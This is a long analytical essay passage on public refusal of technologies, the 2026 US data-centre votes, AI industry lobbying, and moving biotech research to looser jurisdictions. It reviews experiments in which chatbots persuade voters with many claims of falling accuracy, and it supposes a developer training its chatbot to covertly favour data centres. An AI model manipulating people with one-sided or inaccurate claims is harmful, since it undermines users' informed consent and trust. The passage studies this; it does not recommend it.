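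American shops stock very little irradiated meat, even though the FDA approved irradiation for poultry in 1990 and for red meat in 1997. Radiation kills bacteria such as salmonella. Companies must label irradiated meat, and shoppers' dislike of the label is one reason shops carry so little. Another is that cooking meat properly also kills the bacteria, so shoppers who refuse irradiated meat give up little. Irradiation is common for spices, because killing the bacteria with heat would spoil the flavour.

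| Technology refused | Research | Approval | Sale or use | Other main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Italy | Continued | Blocked since 1987 | Ended in 1990, imports continue | Cost |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Continued | Ended by law | Ended in 2023 | Few |
| GM crops in the EU | Reduced | Slow, rare for growing | Little growing, large feed imports | Cost of the rules |
| Golden Rice in the Philippines | Field tests halted in 2024 | Granted in 2021, revoked in 2024 | Stopped in 2024 | Poor yields before 2019 |
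| Cultivated meat in US states | Continued | Granted nationally in 2023 | Banned in seven states by September 2025 | Cost |
| Irradiated meat in the US | Continued | Granted | Legal but rare | Cooking as a substitute |

### The votes on data centres

In November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, which AI depends on, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the result. The data centres won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Overall, 77 per cent of voters sided against them, and citizens rather than officials had proposed more than half of the measures, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

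The 77 per cent is not a national figure, since campaigners propose measures where they expect support. But the Washington Examiner opinion article *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their own area.

Voters objected mainly to the effects of the data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion, and Mahoney adds water use and air pollution. Someone can vote against a data centre for all these reasons and still use a chatbot every day, so the votes are weak evidence that people reject AI. They are good evidence for Juma's account, because neighbours bear the burdens while most of the benefits go elsewhere.

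Because the objections are practical, developers might be able to meet some of them, for example by paying for new power lines. Money is less likely to satisfy people who want a say. Mahoney traces the movement partly to Black environmental campaigners in Memphis, whose long-standing demand is for a real voice in whether a polluting facility comes to their community at all. (Companies can also spend money on campaigns to change voters' minds.)

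### Whether the votes slow AI or move it

Local votes can come too late to stop the project that provoked them. Port Washington, a small Wisconsin city, held the first US referendum against data centres in April 2026, and voters backed restrictions by about two to one, according to Katzenberger (2026), *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*. But the restrictions covered only future data centres. Builders were already at work on a large one for OpenAI and Oracle, due to open in 2028, and business groups challenged the measure in court, according to *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S*.

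Other bans are harder to reverse. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reported that 88 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a citywide ban that only another vote can lift. A developer can still build in another town. By one estimate in the Washington Examiner article, more than 1,500 data centres are in development in the United States. If each of the 40 lost votes stopped one of them, that would be less than 3 per cent.

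Even a much larger loss might cause only a short delay, because computing power is growing so fast. Suppose it would double every year without refusals, and refusals always keep the total 20 per cent lower. AI companies would then reach any given amount about four months late. If refusals kept the total 50 per cent lower, the companies would be a year late. Refusals would cause much longer delays if they slowed the growth rate itself. If computing power doubled only every two years, companies would take ten years to reach the level they would otherwise have reached in five.

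Local votes would have that effect only if they spread to states or the federal government. There are signs of this in Texas. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship in November, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The state's senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end a tax exemption for data centres that could cost Texas about $3.3 billion. Ending the exemption would make building there more expensive, and a long moratorium would be hard to offset quickly elsewhere because Texas has so much construction.

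If growth comes to depend on computing power, as Restrepo expects, a large country might hold back the whole economy by refusing permission to build, though no single town could.

### Whether AI's rewards are too large to refuse

Public rejection has held back some of these technologies for decades. Italy has had no operating nuclear power stations since 1990, and EU farmers still grow almost no GM crops three decades after Americans started. Both refusals happened in rich democracies whose scientists understood the technology well. Refusals that long would outlast the 5 to 10 years in which AI is forecast to transform medicine. But none of these technologies was rejected worldwide, and several refusals weakened once the benefits became large and obvious. Belgium reconsidered nuclear power after a gas crisis, and Greenpeace and Masipag asked a Philippine court to spare the GM imports that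 fed the country's animals.

Besiroglu, who expects explosive growth, thinks AI's rewards would be too great for governments to forgo for long. The precedents do involve far smaller rewards. Farming makes up a little over 1 per cent of the EU's economy. GM maize raised productivity by an average of 30 per cent in four Philippine provinces, according to a speaker at an ISAAA event. If GM crops did the same for every farm in the EU, the EU's total output would rise by only about 0.4 per cent. Explosive growth would multiply it several times over within a decade.

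Voters in a country that refused AI would also notice the lost growth sooner. If their economy grew by 2 per cent a year while a neighbour's grew by 20 per cent, the neighbour's output would be more than twice as large after five years, even if the two had started at the same size. With GM crops, few voters could have noticed a loss of 0.4 per cent. This difference is the best reason to think that broad refusals of AI would not last as long as those of GM crops.

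But voters usually decide on one data centre, one medical rule or one kind of judge at a time, rather than on AI as a whole, and each refusal may mean giving up about as little as refusing GM maize did. A refusal can also continue when its drawbacks are plain. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors during an energy crisis and against majority opinion.

Public acceptance also depends on who gets the rewards. In Restrepo's model, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero as computing power grows. If output rose tenfold but most of the gain went to the owners of computing power, many voters would see the pattern that Juma found most likely to provoke resistance. Governments that wanted to accept AI might first have to share the gains widely.

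Besiroglu's claim is therefore better supported for the world as a whole than for any one country or stage. At least some large countries would probably accept a technology with such rewards, as China and Brazil did with GM crops. The countries that refused could then import many of the benefits, as Italy does with nuclear electricity and the EU does with GM feed. Being able to import reduces what a country loses by refusing, so its refusal could last longer, but it would also do less to hold back AI elsewhere.

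## Whether AI persuasion and lobbying could overcome public refusal

Public refusal can hold AI back only if those who profit from AI cannot easily reverse it. They might do so by persuading voters, perhaps with AI, or by lobbying the officials who decide. Over a longer period, people might lose the power to refuse because nobody needs their work any more.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with AI models that argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The leading models of early 2025 raised agreement by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive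 than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36 to 42 per cent of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

The table shows how much several changes added to the effect.

| Change | Extra agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
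| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring the argument to the person helped very little. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring, but unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, they found none from interaction either. Hackenburg and colleagues also showed that using a second model to choose its replies made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. A campaign group with little money could use this method, so persuasive AI will not be limited to big companies.

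The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the more claims they made, the less accurate they tended to be. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift agreement by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

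Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested AI persuasion during real election campaigns. Among about 2,300 Americans in 2024, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters moved about 10 points. Americans probably moved less because most already had firm opinions of both candidates. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers told them to be truthful.

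Newer models can be more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's, so it seems to come from the amount of information rather than from better arguments.

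AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a short conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

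### From a paid experiment to a campaign

All these researchers paid people to take part, so participants had a reason to keep reading. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and it is unclear whether the effect would be the same in a real campaign. Most people would not choose to discuss planning policy with a chatbot for nine minutes. If 2 per cent of voters had such a conversation and it moved them by 10 points, average opinion would move by 0.2 points.

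Ordinary campaigning has the same problem. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that the best estimate of its average effect on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. AI may still be cheaper. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of getting people's attention. It also found that traditional methods were much easier to scale up.

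In the data centre votes of November 2026, 77 per cent of voters sided against the developers. Whether AI could reverse such a result depends heavily on how many opponents it talks to. If 48 per cent of opponents changed sides after a conversation with AI, as in the experiment with debaters, developers could bring opposition down to half by getting about 73 per cent of opponents to have that conversation just before the vote. This assumes that people change their minds about a building site near their homes as easily as they did about national policies, and that the other side does nothing in response.

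In a real campaign, opponents can try to discredit the AI. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a 2026 experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that telling people ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 per cent. Opponents can also use AI themselves. If both sides use it mainly to get existing supporters to vote, the more popular side gains more. In the Gallup poll on local data centres, 71 per cent of Americans were opposed, so at most 29 per cent were in favour. If AI brought an extra tenth of each group to the polls, opponents would gain about seven votes for every three gained by developers.

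The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. A brief change of opinion at the right moment could still be enough for a developer, who needs permission to build only once, but a company selling an AI therapist needs customers who are still willing to use it next year.

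The best reason to expect larger effects is that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so AI companies may not have to recruit an audience. If a developer trained its chatbot to favour data centres whenever the subject came up, the developer could reach people repeatedly without running a campaign. None of these experiments tested months of such exposure. People could compare one company's chatbot with another's, but that would help less if all the companies wanted the same thing.

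### Money in the 2026 midterms

So far the AI industry has relied mainly on the traditional method, campaign money. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

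The two networks spent much of their money against each other. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

It spent $4.8 million, its most on any competitive race in November, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She also lost, to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

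White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, counted together, were on the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Both industries still have high win rates because they also give to candidates who are almost certain to win. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of its 18 competitive ones.

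These losses don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats won a landslide, and many of the largest sums were spent backing Republicans. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published had records strongly in favour of AI. But Republicans were much more supportive of data centres than Democrats, so a swing against the party for any reason would have produced a similar result.

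Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports a poll in which only 1 per cent of voters named AI as what drove their vote. Hendrix (2026), in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. These results can both be true if the first poll asked for the single most important issue, since a voter can care about AI but care more about prices. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more people cited corruption and the cost of living than AI.

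Whatever caused the result, the industry's money did not prevent it. Rijo (2026) reported in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upended Republican plans to override state AI laws. Hashim (2026) thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, and in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity.

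### Influence without winning votes

An unpopular industry will probably struggle to get its way in an election. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011) argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* that companies have the most influence over technical questions that few voters are following. They have expertise that officials need, and politicians risk little by agreeing with them. This advantage shrinks once the public takes an interest.

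In a May 2025 survey, more than 70 per cent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. President Trump nevertheless acted against state AI laws later that year, which *As the US Midterms Approach* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes as siding with industry lobbyists. The industry got this action from the president without persuading the public.

Companies can also draft legislation. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the evaluators who test models would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage overriding some state laws, according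 to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Companies commonly draft bills, and a developer may know better than a legislator which rules would work. But critics could object to this draft in public only because somebody leaked it. This fits Culpepper's account and suggests that companies will find it easier to shape the details of AI rules than to overturn a refusal that voters care about.

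Public comments are another way to influence officials. American agencies usually have to invite comments on a proposed rule, and software can make support or opposition look larger than it is. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on a plan to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them, and one student who opposed the repeal had submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

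Those comments were crude, and many used the same wording. AI can write each one differently. Weiss (2019), in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, used an early language model, GPT-2, to send 1,001 comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received, and people asked to pick out the fakes did no better than if they had guessed. (Weiss then told the officials, who removed them.)

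However, agencies have to respond to the significant points in comments rather than count them as votes, so a thousand people making the same point add little to it. Fake comments are more dangerous where elected politicians decide and treat them as a sign of what voters want. In agencies, AI may slow approval, the opposite of what its makers want. Opponents of a data centre could use it to raise hundreds of separate technical objections, each needing a reply.

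### If nobody needs people's work

The midterms took place in an economy that still depends on human workers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control once the economy no longer depends on their work, even if no AI system or person tries to take it from them.

Their argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people. People can reward or punish politicians through their votes and companies through what they buy. Governments also depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies depend on staff. A government that mistreats its people risks strikes, lost revenue and soldiers who refuse orders. As AI replaces these people, governments and companies can ignore them with less risk.

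Kulveit and colleagues also think people's losses of influence in different parts of society will reinforce each other. If AI companies earn a growing share of income, they can spend more on lobbying for friendlier rules. Those rules then let them automate more work, and AI that produces much of what people read and watch can make this seem normal. People would normally use politics to correct the economy, or public debate to correct politics, but both checks would be weakening at the same time.

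Besiroglu argues more narrowly that people lose bargaining power when nobody needs their labour. Restrepo's model suggests how far this could go. If computing power grew until workers earned 1 per cent of all income, a government taxing all income at the same rate would get 99 per cent of its income tax revenue from the owners of computing power. That would give the government a strong financial reason to listen to those owners.

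Countries that live off oil are a common comparison, because their rulers often need little tax from the population and give it little say. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. Pensioners are a more encouraging case. Most no longer work, yet governments in many democracies are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and who expect to retire one day. No country has yet reached the point where almost nobody's work is needed.

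Stages that require people because of their status might preserve some of this bargaining power. If the law still demands volunteers for drug trials and a vote before a data centre is built, people's agreement is needed even when their work is not. They could ask for something in return, such as a share of the profits. But this power lasts only as long as the law does, and people might need another kind of bargaining power to stop a government from repealing it. The structural argument is therefore a reason to protect these rights while most people's work still gives them influence.

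Kulveit and colleagues' argument is of little use for predicting the next few years. AI companies' political spending had limited success in 2026, and voters had no difficulty refusing data centres. If the argument is right, the first signs of trouble would be less visible, such as governments that keep holding votes but pay less attention to the results.

### When persuasion makes consent invalid

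If AI persuades people to approve something they had refused, the method of persuasion determines whether the AI has satisfied the need for human approval or bypassed it.

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, distinguish persuasion from coercion and manipulation. A persuader offers reasons that people can accept or reject for themselves. Coercion uses a threat that people can't reasonably resist. Manipulation covers the other ways of getting someone to agree, such as lying, hiding a relevant fact or exploiting panic. It undermines consent when it leaves the person with too little control over the decision.

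On this view, a true and relevant argument doesn't make consent invalid, whether a person or an AI offers it. If a woman refuses a vaccine because she believes it contains live virus, and a chatbot correctly explains that it does not, her later agreement is better informed than her refusal was. It would be odd to count that agreement as consent if a nurse had corrected her but not if software had. The AI's skill at persuasion is not an objection in itself, since an excellent doctor also explains things persuasively.

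But true arguments can still mislead. A chatbot recruiting for a drug trial could truthfully describe 20 possible benefits and never mention the risk of liver damage. The political scientist Lisa Argyle makes a similar point about democracy in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*. The ideal of voters following the better argument works only if they can consider reliable information about many positions, and an AI that argues for one side gives them only part of that information.

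The experiments also raise doubt about whether people respond to the quality of an argument. Hackenburg and Wagner's team found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. People who would have believed a false claim just as readily have not checked the true one. Their consent might still be valid, since patients also believe true statements from doctors without checking them, but its validity would then depend on whether the source deserves their trust.

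The amount of information matters for a similar reason. Hackenburg and Wagner's team suggest three explanations for why many claims persuade people more than a few do. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person. In both cases, people are responding to reasons. The third explanation is that people take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. An AI that produced 40 claims to have this effect would be closer to manipulation, even if every claim were true. The data don't show which explanation is right.

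The standard should also depend on what people are agreeing to. Researchers have a duty to tell volunteers the risks of a drug they want to test, so they could not defend a one-sided chatbot by saying that volunteers were free to look up the rest. Campaigners have no such duty. Voters expect them to be partial, and a vote counts even if the voter was poorly informed. Voters are protected because someone else argues the other side. AI would threaten a referendum most if only one side could afford it, or if the companies supplying it decided which positions it would argue for.

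Studies have not found that telling people AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive, but telling them the AI is biased against their side does. Disclosing whose interests a chatbot serves may therefore protect people better than labelling it as a chatbot. A waiting period between the conversation and the decision would also help, because it gives people time to check what they have heard and listen to someone who disagrees. For a trial volunteer, a delay of a few days would usually be short compared with the months of follow-up.

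## Moving research and products to places with looser rules

Developers who cannot win over one country's voters or officials can turn to jurisdictional arbitrage, which means moving the work to a place whose rules allow what the home jurisdiction forbids or delays. A human requirement in one country limits the whole world only if other countries share it, or if that country controls something the work needs, such as money, materials or customers.

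### Experiment, evidence and sale

National rules can stop a new treatment at three points. Investigators need permission to run the experiment in the country where the subjects are. A regulator, often in another country, must accept the results as evidence. The company then needs permission and willing customers in each country where it wants to sell.

In three-person IVF, these steps happened in different places. Doctors take the nucleus of a patient's egg, which holds most of her DNA, and put it into a donor egg whose own nucleus has been removed. American law prevents the FDA from reviewing trials of the technique. When Stein (2018) visited a clinic in Kyiv, it was the only one in the world known to be using the technique to treat infertility. A year later, doctors at a Ukrainian clinic reported that the technique did not improve the chances of having a baby for women aged 37 and over,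 according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Controversial ‘3-Parent Baby’ Fertility Technique Fails to Deliver for Older Women* (2019). Doctors in countries that had banned the procedure could use that finding too.

The treatment remained unavailable in Florida even though Ukraine permitted it. Local 10's *South Florida couple’s IVF journey leads to overseas fertility procedure* (2026) describes a patient who planned to have it in Ukraine but went to Albania instead, because the doctors had moved there to escape the war. ASRM's *Cross-border reproductive care* (2022) lists cost, privacy and better access as other reasons patients cross borders for fertility care, and notes that there is no accurate count of how many do.

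Research is easier to move than sales, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 50 countries have hospitals good enough to test a treatment, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of allowing it. There is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one would allow the experiment, but on average only two or three would allow the treatment's sale. In practice the chances are not independent, because governments copy each other and sign the same declarations. Even so, a company that wants to sell worldwide has to win permission country by country, as the makers of GM crops found in Europe.

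### Early trials in Australia and China

Australia lets companies start most early trials by notifying its regulator, the TGA, once an ethics committee has approved the plan. The TGA does not assess the scientific data itself, though some high-risk biological products need a fuller review. In the United States, a company has to send the FDA a detailed application and wait 30 days. Because that wait is short, much of the saving in Australia comes from having less to prepare. Australia also attracts small companies with a tax rebate of up to 43.5 per cent of their research spending.

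An overseas company cannot sponsor an Australian trial, according to the TGA's *Clinical trial notification (CTN) form* (2024), so it needs a subsidiary or partner in Australia. This gives the authorities a sponsor within their jurisdiction if a volunteer is harmed.

The company Interius used Australia as a first step in testing a form of CAR-T therapy, which gives a patient's own immune cells a gene that makes them attack cancer. Doctors usually modify the cells in a laboratory, but Interius wanted to do it inside the body. It began its first human trial in Australia in October 2024 and, after a separate decision by the German regulator, had permission to extend it to Germany early in 2025, according to Oncology Pipeline's *In vivo Car-T gains traction*.

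In China, doctors can run an investigator-initiated trial with the approval of their hospital and its ethics committee, without a licence from the national drug regulator. BioWorld's *CAR T pipelines bloom to treat world’s largest cancer population* reports that by January 2024 China had registered more than 300 CAR-T trials and overtaken the United States. China's huge number of cancer patients also helps explain this lead.

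Western companies use these trials too. Endpoints News reports that the American company Umoja has run one, that Gilead has a deal with a Chinese firm to test cell therapies faster, and that some start-ups rely on such trials for their first human data. The Belgian company EsoBiotec treated its first patient in a Chinese trial. Only a handful of patients had received the treatment when AstraZeneca agreed in March 2025 to buy EsoBiotec for up to $1 billion.

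If trials can start sooner in a country with looser rules, stricter countries may loosen theirs too. According to Endpoints News, some American investors want the FDA to copy China and allow local approval of first trials in people.

Selling the drug in the United States remains harder. Eli Lilly and its Chinese partner Innovent asked the FDA to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug, based on a trial run entirely in China. In early 2022 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the agency should require more evidence that the results applied to American patients, and the agency turned the drug down.

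### Gene therapy in Próspera

Próspera, a privately run zone with its own regulations on the Honduran island of Roatán, advertises its "flexible" rules to drug developers, according to Fattorini (2025), in *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging*. Minicircle, a Texas start-up, set up a clinical site there in 2021. Its injected therapy makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. By 2023 medical tourists were travelling to Roatán for the treatment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical Tourists Go to Honduras for a Supposed Fountain of Youth* (2023).

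Participants in a later Minicircle study can have memory and blood tests in the United States, but they receive the gene therapy in Honduras, outside the FDA's jurisdiction (CenterWatch's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy*). The plan was to enrol 30 people aged 50 to 80, with no placebo group, according to the study's registration details on Tundra Space.

A study like this would produce little knowledge even if everything went well. If none of the 30 had a serious reaction, the therapy could still cause serious reactions in almost a tenth of patients. If their memory scores improved, it might be because they had taken the test before. Looser rules let a company skip the placebo group, but they don't make up for the information lost by skipping it.

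Ivan Morgunov, who runs Unlimited Bio, another company in Próspera, told Pharmaceutical Technology that most of its patients come from outside Honduras and that he too doubts whether regulators such as the FDA would accept data from there. Próspera may therefore work better as a destination for paying patients than as a route to approval elsewhere.

### Montana's experimental treatment centres

Montana has loosened the rules on using new treatments rather than on first testing them. The Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) lets licensed centres provide treatments that have passed phase 1, the first round of human testing, but lack FDA approval. Most American states have "right to try" laws for the terminally ill, but Montana's law refers to a patient's "desired health outcomes" as well as to diseases, so a healthy person who wants to live longer could qualify.

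Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose. If 10 per cent of drugs that enter human trials succeed, as Teslo reports, and about half get through phase 1, then about one in five of those will win approval. Most of the drugs Montana's centres could offer would therefore turn out not to work well enough or not to be safe enough.

The law keeps the consent requirement and in one respect strengthens it, by recommending recorded conversations that check whether the patient has understood, as an alternative to a signed form. Draft rules published in April 2026 would also require a review board of at least four people with no financial interest in the centre, including a doctor, a researcher and an ethicist. Centres would have to report harmful events within five days. As of May, final rules were expected, according to Duane Morris' *Montana's Draft Rules for Experimental Treatment Centers Under SB 535*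 (2026).

Federal law still generally prohibits access to unapproved drugs, as Duane Morris points out, so companies that supply the centres take a legal risk. They could also face patent claims, because the usual exemption for research may not cover treatment at a centre.

### Self-driving tests in Arizona

Software and machines can be relocated faster than hospitals. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. California cancelled the registrations of 16 cars, and within days Uber sent cars by lorry to Arizona, which required no special permit. Each car had a safety driver, so the dispute was over official permission for the tests rather than a rule requiring a human driver.

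In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The state suspended Uber's tests eight days later, and the company closed its Arizona programme that May. Unlike the safety driver, Herzberg had not agreed to take part in the experiment. Nobody else could consent to the risk on her behalf, so she depended on the state to set limits.

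Waymo needed California's permission to charge for driverless rides there, even though it already had permission in Arizona. Its driverless service had been open to the public around Phoenix for almost three years when California let the company charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, in August 2023. Experience in Phoenix probably helped Waymo's case.

### Gene-edited babies

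In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes He had edited when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. A court later revealed a third child. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. He spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific American. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. No journal published the experiment's results.

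By 2026 these were still the only three children known to have come from edited embryos, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. Condemnation may have deterred others, but so may the difficulty of the technique and the risk of harmful changes elsewhere in the DNA. Scientific American reports that some people have taken the births as evidence of safety because nobody has reported problems. Even if all three children are healthy, a defect could still affect more than 60 per cent of children edited in this way.

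Since then, several companies have tested how far the condemnation extends. Bootstrap Bio, in California, planned human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by Jewish World Review. It stopped work in late 2025 because it could not find enough investors. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, closed after about four months when its founders had a dispute. One of them, Eriona Hysolli, told WIRED that the dispute involved a separate company of the same name in the Cayman Islands.

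Preventive, in San Francisco, is better funded, with $30 million from backers including Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) found in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that Preventive had been looking for places that allow embryo editing and that its executives had privately spoken of an interested couple. Long told KQED that one possibility was the United Arab Emirates, where the practice is legal.

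Cathy Tie, the Manhattan Genomics founder who stayed in the field, now runs Origin Genomics. The company said at its launch in March 2026 that it would operate only in the United States and that an independent ethics board would oversee its research. American law allows privately funded editing in the laboratory. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes the company testing its method on cells in New York. For treatment, Tie points to state right-to-try laws as a way around the federal ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

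Montana's law requires a treatment to have passed phase 1 but doesn't say in which country, so a first trial abroad might help a company argue that it could offer embryo editing in Montana. The argument could easily fail, since federal law would still apply and the statute was written with patients in mind, not embryos. Even so, a company might try to combine one country's loose rules on experiments with another place's loose rules on use.

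Condemnation of embryo editing has not been universal enough to close every country to it or stop rich backers from funding it. But none of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy, and the two that closed did so because of a lack of money or internal conflict. Whether condemnation can stop the practice will not really be tested until a company has a method that works and a government willing to host it.

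### What holds arbitrage back

The strongest check on companies moving research abroad is usually their wish to sell in a large market. A company can run a trial abroad without the FDA's permission, but for the FDA to accept the results, the trial must follow good clinical practice, a set of standards for running trials and recording data. According to the FDA, these include approval by an independent ethics committee and informed consent from the subjects. The agency must also be able to inspect the site to check the data. A country that wants to attract drug companies therefore has a reason to keep requiring consent even if it relaxes everything else.

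FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008) replaced the Declaration of Helsinki with this standard, good clinical practice. Health advocates objected that the change weakened ethical protection, according to Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized*. The declaration covers questions that good clinical practice largely leaves open, such as when researchers may give patients a placebo even though a proven treatment exists.

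Conditions on foreign data also have a gap, because they apply only to the evidence in an application and a company can learn from a trial it never submits. It could test ten drugs somewhere with poor protection for volunteers, then run a proper trial of only the best one. The FDA would have good evidence for that drug but might know little about how the company chose it.

Fewer people buy a treatment when insurance doesn't cover it. Montana's law does not require insurers to pay for experimental treatment, and patients must acknowledge that they are liable for the cost. Minicircle's injection has sold for about $25,000. At that price, companies that move to places with looser rules can supply a few thousand wealthy customers but will not change the health of a population.

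Leading medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone and to report ethics approval and consent. These requirements matter to scientists who want recognition and to companies that want doctors to trust their drugs, but a clinic that sells directly to tourists can avoid them because it doesn't need to publish in a journal.

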